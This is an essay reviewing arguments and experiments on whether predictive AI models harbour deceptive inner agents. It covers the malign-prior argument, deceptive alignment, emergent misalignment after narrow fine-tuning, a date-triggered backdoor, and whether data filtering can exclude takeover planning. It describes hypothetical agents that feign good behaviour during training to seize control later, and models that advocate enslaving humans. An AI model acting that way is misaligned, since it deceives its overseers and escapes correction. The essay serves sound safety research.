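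Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines using this prior to predict what somebody will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room around them. Another could simulate the whole Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning. The third program may well be shorter than the second, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is now. A fourth could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, then print whatever the person types in the inhabitants' simulation.

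Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that programs of this last kind could corrupt the universal prior's predictions. In outline:

1. A good predictor of a complex world has to take many explanations seriously, and it favours those that reproduce the data so far.
2. Some very short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of these beings will realise that predictors elsewhere may be using the universal prior, and that events in their own universe contribute to it.
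4. They can gain influence over such a predictor by reproducing the data it has seen, and then adding a false continuation at an important moment.
5. The predictor gives these beings substantial weight, because "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a simple explanation.
6. So it repeats their chosen errors, which could, for example, lead people to build an AI that takes control on the beings' behalf.

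According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers this possibly correct, rather than likely, for the advanced systems people will actually build.

Xu tried to estimate how short such a program could be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. The rule takes between 6 and 96 bytes to write, depending on the programming language. Xu allows about 8 bytes for a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life, which is a guess, since nobody has found such a pattern. Another 2 bytes are for an instruction that says which cell to read and how often. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, Xu thinks it would take at least a million bytes of observations to establish that somebody is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. Any program that explains those observations has to be long,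 and the description of the beings' universe would be a tiny part of it.

The beings can also concentrate their efforts. If only one universe in a million or a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, they can ignore the rest, which increases their weight in the universes they target by 20 to 30 bits. If they care only about the most important thousandth of decisions, they gain another 10 bits.

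As with the switching planner, one objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the change adds nothing to the program's length, because the beings decide on it themselves and their decision follows from the laws of their universe.

### Are the beings the shortest route?

Cohen and Hutter accept that the beings are a coherent explanation of the data but deny that they are a simple one. The beings don't know which data a given predictor has seen, so they have to choose at random from some distribution over worlds that are important and exploitable. Call that distribution $Q$. A program could sample from $Q$ directly, without any beings. Both programs would then have to specify which of the worlds in $Q$ is ours, and where in our world the data comes from. These parts are the same length in each,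 so they cancel:

$$L_{\text{beings}} - L_{\text{direct}} = L(\text{beings who sample from } Q) - L(Q).$$

The beings have more weight only if describing a universe that produces them is a shorter way of specifying $Q$ than describing $Q$ directly. Cohen and Hutter think this very unlikely, because intelligent beings would not inevitably adopt a scheme that used up resources and that they could never check had worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simplest explanation of a predictor's data, we ought to accept the same explanation of our own experience.

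Christiano argues that evolution can produce complicated ideas from simple laws. The idea of being "important to somebody's decisions", for example, is hard to write as a computer program, but any advanced civilisation would understand it. Xu compares this with an imaginary programming language in which every character must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to type one awkward command that starts an ordinary language, then write the rest in that. A universe with intelligent life might be a similar shortcut to ideas that are awkward to express in the prior's language.

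Cohen and Hutter cite a 2021 debate in which Cohen argued that the beings could not observe which part of their universe the program reads out. Any guess they made would be no better than chance, so the explanation has to include the bits needed to make the guess correct. Christiano replied that the rival explanation has the same problem to a worse degree, because a data file on one hard drive is extremely awkward to read out of a simulated universe. The beings' message only has to be easier to read out than that file, and they can send it through many easily read places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe.

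Cohen then assigned each step a rough number of bits, with 18 for the beings to emerge, 18 for their universe not to have produced any output before they could control it, 40 for them to guess correctly about the output, 15 for them to decide to reproduce data from important worlds, and 5 for them to decide to insert an error. The total is 96 bits, against 30 for a program that samples from important worlds directly, so the beings would have odds of about one in $10^{20}$. Christiano objected that a program could look for signals that the beings had deliberately made easy to find. This would replace several of the steps, and he thought such a program would be shorter than one that looks for important predictors. By the end, Cohen tentatively thought that these two programs differed in length by only 8 to 15 bits, a factor of between about 250 and 33,000. Neither man could measure the lengths,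 and their estimates depended heavily on how they described each program.

Cole Wyeth, who had long shared Cohen and Hutter's intuition, partly changed his mind. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he points out that the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, the data could as easily have come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera. Data from a decision-maker is therefore improbable, and beings who are interested only in decision-makers would explain why the data comes from one. We know that our thinking happens in brains, so we don't need this explanation. This is a good answer to the claim that we would have to believe in the beings too. But sampling directly from $Q$ would explain the data's source just as well, because $Q$ also contains only important worlds.

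Wyeth still doubts that the beings would succeed. Their universe has to be simple and produce life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes extra bits. They also need a lot of computing power and have to care about influencing universes they will never see. Each important moment that passes without interference counts against them. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

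The total harm the beings could do to prediction also has a mathematical limit. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant describes a version of Solomonoff's method restricted to programs below a fixed length and running time. Its total expected loss exceeds that of any program in the collection by at most roughly that program's length in bits. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the predictor can therefore lose only about 1,000 bits, however long it runs. But giving the correct continuation a probability of 1% loses just 6.6 bits, so the limit allows about 150 errors of that size. Another participant objects that an agent among the programs could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction. A limit on the number of errors is much less reassuring if an agent can choose when to make them than if they occur at random.

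### From the universal prior to neural networks

A neural network can't run a simulated universe until life evolves in it, because the network has a fixed number of operations for each word and the simulation would need more. This limit is much stricter than a penalty for running time added to the universal prior, which doesn't by itself rule such programs out. The *speed prior* adds a penalty of one bit whenever a program's running time doubles, so the penalty for a simulation that takes $10^{60}$ steps is only about 200 bits.

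This rules out the version in which the beings are literally simulated inside the predictor. Xu thought the difficulty of computing the universal prior might make the argument irrelevant in practice, but also noted that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. An unsigned review of Xu's post explains that a sufficiently intelligent system could reason about other civilisations in general terms without simulating them, as we can reason about the chance of life on other planets without simulating biology. The review gives the example of a mind that wakes up surrounded by wizards who ask it to save their world. The mind wonders why it is itself rather than someone or something else, decides that the best explanation is that distant beings are simulating it, and starts serving those beings instead of the wizards.

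In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi likewise argues that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's method.

But this reasoning would do little to improve the predictions of a network trained on human text. The text already has an excellent ordinary explanation, which is that people wrote it. The network also doesn't need to locate its data in the universe, because training fits its parameters to the data directly. Explanations involving the beings had an advantage over ordinary ones mainly because they could specify that location more briefly. A far more capable system might reach the reviewer's conclusion by itself, but the conclusion would also have to change its predictions, and training would have to leave those changes in place. The argument therefore seems weak as an account of what current language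 models learn, though it does show that an ideal preference for short explanations would not guarantee safety.

The lengths also depend on the language, as they did for Krueger's planners. The usual answer is that versions of the universal prior based on different languages come to agree as data accumulates. Nobody can compute the universal prior either, and the usual answer to that is that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers conflict, because the approximations don't always come to agree. Any real predictor is at best an approximation, so more data may not remove the effect of an unfortunate choice of language.

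### An agent that waits for training to end

The most discussed route to an inner agent doesn't involve other universes. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which introduced the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Applied to a predictor of human behaviour, the argument goes as follows:

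1. One network that would score well works out what a person would do in each context and reports it.
2. Another network contains an inner agent with a goal of its own, which controls the output.
3. This agent believes that it is inside a program on Earth, that training will change its parameters if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world once training is over.
4. It therefore predicts people accurately throughout training, to prevent training from changing its goal.
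5. After training, it uses its outputs to take control.
6. The two networks score equally well, so the score doesn't determine which one training produces.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper, including all its examples, was about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Hubinger and many others believe the argument also covers predictors, but the version above is Cohen and Hutter's adaptation. The 2019 paper claims only that deceptive alignment might occur.

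Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, takes the opposite view in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He sees the central problem as the lack of a sound argument that *rules out* harmful inner agents, and he thinks people waste effort attacking stories that were only meant as illustrations. He mentions someone who believed that such agents would arise in systems rewarded for pursuing goals but not in pure predictors such as GPT. Demski thinks this misses the point, because we have no theory of when inner agents appear.

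Demski's standard is appropriate for certifying a system as safe. But to judge how likely an inner agent is to arise, we have to look at what it would need and whether training would provide that.

### Where would the agent's beliefs come from?

Cohen and Hutter first object to the beliefs in step 3. If an inner agent appears during training, it does so because it helps the network make accurate predictions. It can do this while treating the present computation as its entire world, in which inputs arrive from somewhere complicated, a prediction goes out, and nothing need exist afterwards. An agent with this view has no future to protect, so it has no reason to deceive anyone.

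Cohen and Hutter also object to the idea that the agent would naturally identify "itself" with a set of parameters that persists from one training step to the next. Nothing in physics determines what an agent should count as itself. Present-day planning programs work without any such idea, because they need only predict what each action would do. Cohen and Hutter criticise Hubinger's later work on predictive models (2023) for assuming that the agent has this belief without showing why it would be useful.

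Demski suggests that text prediction supplies more of these beliefs than other tasks would. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits would have to learn about computers, training and human institutions from scratch before an agent inside it could deceive anyone. A network trained on a large collection of text will already have learned about these things, because people write about them. Such text also describes people with goals, so an inner agent could reuse the network's existing machinery for goals and plans.

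This provides the general knowledge but not the belief that it applies to the current computation. A language model might represent the fact that gradient descent changes a network's parameters without connecting it to the sentence it is predicting. During training on stored text, making this connection would almost never improve a prediction, because the text was written by people who were not describing this network's current training step, and the correct next word is the same whether or not the network represents that it is being trained. Step 3 is therefore possible for a language model, but the prediction score hardly rewards its last and most important part.

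An inner agent would also need a goal that makes deception worthwhile. If it wants only to predict the current word, it gains nothing by waiting. It has to care about something that happens many training steps later, and the score doesn't reward that either. Such a goal would have to arise as a by-product of something useful. A routine for predicting ambitious people, for example, would contain long-term goals, but as descriptions of those people.

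### Would training wear the agent away?

Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that a deceptive agent could not protect itself during training. The network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, the "imitator", and during training the agent only gives permission to use the imitator's answer. Because the agent always gives permission, the network would produce the same answers without it. A network that has to make good use of its parameters could therefore use the agent's parameters for something more useful, such as recognising exceptions that the imitator misses.

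The agent also has very little control over how training changes it. Each update adjusts an enormous number of parameters, but the agent's only choice is, in effect, whether to approve the imitator's answer. If it doesn't, the prediction gets worse and training corrects it. If it does, the update will probably still not be zero, and the agent has no way to cancel it.

A toy network shows where this argument is strong and where it isn't. Suppose the network's probability for what the person actually did is

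$$p = gq + (1-g)r,$$

where $q$ is the imitator's probability, $r$ is the probability the agent would prefer to give, and $g$ is the degree to which the agent approves. Let $g = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that the agent's parameters can set $z$ to any number while $g$ stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent changes $z$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial z} = \frac{(q-r)\,g(1-g)}{p}.$$

When $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, training pushes an agent that approves to a degree of 0.9 firmly towards approval, with a push of 0.078. At a degree of 0.999, the push is only 0.0008. Training would therefore quickly correct a hesitant agent, but the score would barely correct one that approves everything with near certainty. That agent's plans for other situations could remain unchanged, because the training data contains none of those situations.

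In this toy network, something other than the score has to wear down the idle parameters. Many training methods shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which has little effect on useful parameters because training to improve the score restores them. If an idle parameter shrank by 3 parts in 100,000 at each step, it would be about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Parameters that the agent shares with the imitator would also change as the imitator improves. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learned to name the subjects of pictures and the performers in recordings. If its training continued with pictures alone, it would gradually lose its ability to recognise performers.

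The objection that training would wear away an inner agent is not offered as conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and it is harder to apply when the same parameters do several jobs. It is weakest where the inner agent consists mostly of machinery that prediction needs. If the agent plans with the same routine that the network uses to predict an ambitious politician, training will maintain that routine. Training would wear away only the extra part that gives the agent its own goal and decides when to act on it, and that part could be small.

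### Is the honest predictor simpler?

If the score leaves both networks in place, the outcome depends on inductive bias, as it did for Krueger's planners. Cohen argued in the discussion of his 2021 post that the honest predictor should be simpler, because a deceptive one has to work out the correct prediction and also decide when to depart from it. Removing the second step would leave a shorter, honest predictor.

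His opponent replied that part of a program's work can take longer to describe than the whole program. For example, a few lines of code can generate a table of a million prime numbers and then look things up in it, but writing out the table itself would take far more than a few lines. Similarly, a short program that reasons well might work out a long and detailed model of human behaviour. A program containing only that model would be honest, but longer than the reasoner that produced it. If the reasoner has aims of its own, then the deceptive program is the shorter one. The opponent said the difficult part was finding out how to get the reasoner without the aims.

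If the models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits is only one part in ten billion, but it changes the odds between them by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Cohen's best estimate was that the honest model was shorter. His opponent was much less sure of this, but would be surprised if the shortest honest and treacherous models differed in length by less than one part in a billion. Demski argues that it may be possible to turn any honest explanation into a treacherous one by inserting a short piece of code. If so, a simplicity bias gives only limited protection, as with the switching planner.

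Limiting computing time instead of length doesn't obviously help. Demski observes that a human brain spends about the same amount of processing on each thing it does, so any limit generous enough for human-level prediction would also allow human-level scheming. A system could also spread a long calculation over many outputs. Some researchers think time limits make inner agents more likely, because a system short of time benefits more from choosing what to think about, as in Yudkowsky's argument from 2008.

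### Counting the possible goals

Because nobody can measure the lengths, some researchers have tried to count possible goals instead. A great many goals would lead a far-sighted agent to behave well during training, because an agent that wants almost anything can get more of it later by surviving now. Only a few are the goals its designers intended, which would have it value good behaviour for itself. Hubinger compared an agent that behaves well for a later reward to Blaise Pascal, who argued that we should believe in God because of what we stand to gain. In a 2023 report on scheming AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave some weight to a cautious version of this kind of argument.

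In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that such counting arguments provide no evidence, because the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to sort 1,000 photographs into cats and dogs, and we show it 100 new ones. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label the new photographs, and only one is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, we would expect roughly half of the network's answers to be wrong. In practice networks often do far better, so training must favour some ways of fitting the data over others.

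Hubinger answered that one should count programs, not the behaviours they produce. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A program that needs only 60 bits can have anything in the other 40, so it has $2^{40}$ versions. A program that needs 90 bits has only $2^{10}$ versions, so the first is about a billion times as common. Programs that label the photographs correctly can therefore easily outnumber those that don't, because "cats have this shape" needs fewer bits than a list of arbitrary exceptions.

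This answers the example of the photographs, but it makes the counting argument depend on description length again. The large number of deceptive goals matters only if an agent with one of them takes few bits to describe. In a discussion of the dispute, one critic complained that the people he knew in the field had never based their expectations on this kind of calculation over programs. Whether or not he is right, the calculation requires the same unknown lengths that Cohen and his opponent could not agree on.

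Counting goals has a further problem when applied to a pure predictor. The count compares agents with different goals, so it assumes that the network contains an agent. The honest network in the deceptive alignment argument has no goal. It works out what people would do and reports it. Even if most agents that behaved well in training were deceptive, we would still need to know how often training a network to predict produces an agent.

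Hubinger (2023) considers agents whose goal really is to predict accurately, and treats this as a relatively hopeful case because accuracy is a simpler goal than, for example, helping people in the ways they would want. An agent with this goal would not have to hide it from its trainers. But if it cared about next year's predictions as well as the current one, it could improve them by making people's lives more predictable, and control over people would help with that. Training on stored text scores each prediction separately, against words somebody has already written, so it never rewards a predictor for changing what people will do next.

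## Do trained models produce behaviour that their training never showed?

Researchers can't measure how many bits it takes to describe an inner agent, but they can leave a behaviour out of a network's training data and check whether the network produces it anyway. What the result means depends on which data lacked the behaviour, because most language models learn in at least two stages. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, which produces the base model. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A behaviour absent from the fine-tuning examples may appear thousands of times in the pretraining text.

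### An imitator that beats the players it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks to predict the moves in human games from the chess site Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The data consisted only of the moves and the result of each game. Each network played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to take roughly 95% of the points from a player rated 1000. The networks had no pretraining, so they could not have learned stronger play from a chess book.

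The networks outplayed the people in their data only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the most likely move when it chooses from the network's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses each move as often as the network predicts it, as a pure imitation learner does. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose a hundred weak players reach a position where only one move saves the game. Forty of them find it, and the other sixty make six different mistakes, with ten players making each one. A good predictor gives the saving move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At a temperature of 1, it saves the game 40% of the time, just like the players. Near 0, it saves the game every time, because the saving move is more probable than any single mistake. The effect is like taking a vote among the players, in which their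 separate errors cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues prove that without lowering the temperature there is no gain, at least in an idealised case where every player is equally likely to have produced each example. If $R(f)$ is the average quality of player $f$'s moves, and the predictor $\bar f$ perfectly reproduces the mixture of $k$ players, then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

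An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the predictor plays no better than the best player.

Voting also fails when people make the same mistake. If all sixty players had made the same mistake in a position, the program would make it every time. This may be why the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' games varied less in common positions, and suggest that voting therefore had fewer separate errors to cancel. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three networks.

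Voting on each step can complete a plan that an individual almost never would. Suppose a plan takes twenty steps, and at each one people make the right choice 40% of the time, more often than any other choice. One person would get through all twenty about once in 90 million attempts, while the vote would succeed every time. But the vote fails if the right choice isn't the most popular one at every step. If only one club player in ten finds a queen sacrifice, the sacrifice loses the vote. Nobody knows how to take over the world, so many of people's mistakes about it are probably shared, and voting would repeat them. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

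Low temperature also changes how often an imitator misbehaves. The office program that steals one time in ten would stop stealing, because honesty is more common. If only one person in a thousand would seize power, an imitator of that population would never do so. But if most people would seize power in some situation, the imitator would do so every time that situation arose.

### Combining what different people know

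*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways an imitator can outdo the people it learned from. One is *skill selection*, in which the imitator follows whoever knows the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. An imitator that reproduces the text is right 84% of the time in both fields, while each person averages 60% across the two. This works even at a temperature of 1, because experts write more about what they know.

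To test this, the researchers invented a world of people, places and occupations, with fictional names so that no pretraining text could contain the facts. Simulated experts wrote about this world, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on their texts. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model answered almost every question correctly, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This supports the worry that an imitator could draw on a different specialist's knowledge at every step of a plan.

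*Skill generalisation* requires an answer that no expert has. One expert might know where a woman was born, and another might know who governs that town, but neither knows who governs the woman's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that one expert did know. The model learned nearly all the single facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions that combined two experts' knowledge. A shortcut based on which names occur together got 20% right. When the researchers let the model write down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

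The model did go beyond its experts, but unreliably. A planner that made each join correctly 60% of the time and could not check its work would get ten in a row right in about 0.6% of attempts. Abreu and colleagues also cite a study in which transformers that had learned separate segments of a path could not work out the whole path. Their own models are tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of what today's leading systems can do. The benefit of writing down the intermediate step probably matters more than these figures, since planners in practice can usually write.

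### Facts that no document states

In the invented world, the training data stated each individual fact directly. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a language model can infer a fact from evidence spread across many documents, none of which states any part of it. The researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city. The statements gave distances and directions from the hidden city to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

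When the researchers later asked what city a code name stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives were dishes from neighbouring countries. It answered without writing out any reasoning and without the distances in its prompt. In another task, the models were fine-tuned only on individual coin flips. To tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, someone would need at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it gave.

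This is consistent with the idea that training produces only what improves the score, because knowing that City 50337 is Paris makes its distances from other cities easier to predict. But it shows that a fact can improve the score without appearing in any document. A predictor might therefore infer a dangerous fact that everyone had deliberately left out, if it helped to explain what they did write.

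The pretraining text included the name of Paris, its position and its cuisine, and lacked only the link to the code name. The models were also much worse at combining their inferences. In a task about arithmetic functions, they could often state a function after seeing examples of its inputs and outputs, but they beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one inferred function to the result of another. The researchers thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about anything that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so that judgement may not apply to later models.

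Training a model on descriptions of an AI's behaviour can also make the model more likely to behave that way when it plays that AI. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. The descriptions did not teach the model German, so that skill came from elsewhere.

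### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, which Betley's team called *emergent misalignment*. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice. The code examples expressed no views about enslaving anyone, so the fine-tuning data did not show this behaviour.

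Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after filtering out anything obviously dangerous. They asked the models each of eight open questions 30 times and had another language model judge the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned. After fine-tuning on harmless advice about the same subjects, the share never exceeded 0.5%.

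This counts directly against premise 4 of the argument from absence, that training does not produce what never improves the score. The fine-tuning used the ordinary prediction score on the assistant's answers. That score had no term for questions about power or politics, so a model that gave bad medical advice and was otherwise unchanged could have scored just as well. Training changed the other answers anyway. The models' inductive bias must have favoured the broad change, as we would expect from Krueger's argument about simple explanations. However, the models had already been through instruction training, so they were not pure predictors, and most of the misbehaviour was talk, such as telling a user that AI should rule, which is far from working out how it could.

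Vetter and colleagues then looked for the source of the misbehaviour by using sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. When they strengthened one of these features in a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on harmless advice, 62% of its answers became misaligned, a higher share than the harmful fine-tuning produced. The harmless version already had the feature, so harmful fine-tuning wasn't needed to create it. Among a million web pages, those that activated such features most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination and scornful opinion posts. The pretraining text of these models is secret, so the pages come from a similar public collection. They show what kind of text activates the features, but they don't prove where the features came from.

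The next step was to fine-tune the models on those pages. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B. For the two kinds of text based on web pages, it shows the most misaligned setting.

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless medical advice | 0% | 1.3% |
| Subtly harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human-written web pages, tidied into answers | 4.6% | 32.1% |
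| New answers a language model wrote from the same pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. Answers that a language model had written from the same pages made it somewhat misaligned, more so than answers written from random pages, for which misalignment reached 4.0%. So training on text about villains isn't enough to make a model villainous. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may lead the model, in its role as an assistant, to adopt a character it learned in pretraining, and that examples written as an assistant's answers do this efficiently. They could not tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference.

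Fine-tuning on good conduct can have a similar effect. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes an experiment based on the Terminator films. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine that protects people in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's machine. Someone who read only the fine-tuning data would have found nothing objectionable. But the model had presumably learned about both films in pretraining, so it could identify the character from the examples and the film from the date.

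### Does the model adopt a new character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that harmful fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more on questions it processes similarly to the fine-tuning prompts. They took 822 questions that a model could answer in a harmful way and measured, before fine-tuning, how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The farther away a question was, the less evil the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. The answers showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, we might instead expect it to misbehave about equally on every subject.

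The form of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Models merely prompted to play an evil character did not show the pattern of distance, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. Similarly, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that a model fine-tuned to tutor people badly in medicine was more likely to tutor them badly in finance than to write bad summaries about medicine.

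Other results fit the persona explanation better. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models while a prompt told the models to play a particular character. If they first trained a model to respond in that role much as it did by default, the effects of later training in the role spread further outside it in all nine conditions. For example, a measure of how far cheating for reward stayed confined to the "Competitor" role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

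The two accounts may be compatible. Similarity to the fine-tuning examples could determine where a model misbehaves, while characters learned in pretraining determine how. Either way, much of the pattern seems to be in place before the harmful training begins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a pretrained model's internal activity could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, across five models, how often a trait appeared within the training subject predicted how often it appeared outside it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested, including one trained on filtered text, so filtering the pretraining text does not necessarily prevent it.

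The measurements are rougher than the correlations may suggest. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores correlated at only 0.6 with those of the language model that judged the rest.

### Recombination and invention

A model can go beyond its fine-tuning data in several ways. It can *recall* something from pretraining, as with the first Terminator. It can *recombine* things it learned separately, as when it joins a code name to what it knows about Paris. *Invention* would require a step or idea that appears in neither its pretraining nor its fine-tuning data.

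None of the fine-tuning experiments shows a model inventing a behaviour. A language model that says AI should enslave humanity is repeating a common idea from science fiction. The chess study avoids this problem because its networks had no earlier training and the researchers removed the stronger players' games. But chess is a narrow skill with fixed rules, and weak players make many good moves. The networks made those moves more consistently than the players did, which requires no new idea about chess.

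A model asked about something missing from its training can give an answer that is fluent but useless as an explanation. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines a language model trained on classical Chinese. Asked about the internet, the model answered in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it said yes and went on to discuss filial piety. These answers combine familiar material in new ways. A plan put together in the same way could be just as fluent and still fail at the first step.

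Still, a takeover might not require invention, since people have already taken most of its likely steps separately. Many human inventions also began as combinations. Gutenberg's printing press combined a screw press, like those people already used for wine, with metal type and an oil-based ink. But he had to experiment for years before it worked, and a predictor can't test combinations during pretraining, although an imitator with tools could do so later.

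The experiments show that a network can produce a behaviour missing from its training data when the data contains the parts of that behaviour. This weakens the argument from absence, but it doesn't show that a predictor could plan a takeover. The experiments don't establish how many parts a network can join, or how well it can tell a plan that works from one that only sounds right.

### Training a model on a world without takeovers

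A better experiment would keep the behaviour out of every stage of training. Researchers can partly do this by pretraining language models only on text from before a cut-off year, as *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes. To check for leaks of later information, its researchers tested the models on 2,344 historical events, looking at how surprising each event was to the model and whether the model could recall it. Researchers could give such a model a problem that people solved only after the cut-off and see whether it finds their solution. But it would be hard to be sure that the solution was new. Charles Ponzi's 1920 fraud, for example, would be a poor test for a model with a 1913 cut-off, because swindlers had run similar schemes in the nineteenth century.

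Artificial data gives more control over training. Askin and colleagues pretrained small networks from scratch on invented tasks, each with two kinds of acceptable answer, and arbitrarily called one kind misaligned. They then fine-tuned the networks to give misaligned answers on one task in one subject area. On the hardest task, the share of misaligned answers in other subject areas rose from about 7% to 15% as misaligned examples went from 32.5% of the pretraining data to all of it. On the easiest task, the share stayed between 15% and 18%. So earlier exposure sometimes makes misbehaviour spread further, but every network had been pretrained on many misaligned examples. Repeating the experiment with none in pretraining would show whether fine-tuning can spread a behaviour that appears nowhere else in a network's training.

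To test planning, researchers could build a simulated country in which hundreds of programmed players trade, vote, form alliances and raise armies. They would record many games and train one network on all of them. A second network would learn only from games in which no player took control of all the others. A third would learn only from those games in the second set that also lacked one useful step, such as bribing another player's guards. The researchers would then start each network from positions where a takeover was possible. If the second network completed a takeover nearly as often as the first, it would have combined familiar steps into a plan it had never seen. If the third network began to bribe guards, that would be much closer to invention.

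The researchers could use the same simulation to test whether the network can plan a takeover and, separately, whether it predicts one. They could show it a player who has already begun a takeover and ask it to continue, which tests whether it can find the remaining steps. They could also show it an ordinary player who suddenly has the chance to take over, which tests whether it predicts that he will.

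It could also address Barnett's objection about ability and willingness. The researchers could write one set of players who would seize control if they could and another who would always refuse, and keep both too weak to try. If the two sets behaved identically in every recorded game, the network's inductive bias alone would determine what it predicted once a player became strong enough. The researchers could then add small clues, such as how players treat weaker neighbours, to measure how much evidence a network needs before it correctly predicts restraint.

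A larger network might find the takeover even if a small one failed to, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes. They would also have to vary the number of steps in the plan, since a network that can combine three familiar steps may be unable to combine thirty.

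## Can dangerous planning be kept out by removing it from the data?

If a model doesn't learn what is absent from its data, deleting text about dangerous subjects before training should make it safer. No document records a successful takeover of the world, so developers would have to delete descriptions of takeover and accounts of human actions that resemble parts of one.

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't plan a coup. She deletes every text about coups, including news reports, officers' memoirs and thrillers, but keeps the rest of history, psychology and logistics. The remaining data will still include the facts that soldiers usually obey their immediate commander, that people who don't know who is in charge wait to see what others do, and that an armoured column needs fuel and clear roads. A thoughtful reader could work out the general idea of a coup from these facts. To prevent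 that, the developer would have to delete much of what people have written about armies, governments and crowds.

A better filter can't keep dangerous planning out of a predictor, because a filter judges one document at a time and a predictor can draw an inference from many. GPT-3.5, for example, worked out that "City 50337" was Paris after training on documents that each gave only the city's distance from another city. A thousand harmless documents contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so nobody could check every combination for what a predictor might infer from it.

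### How a filter works

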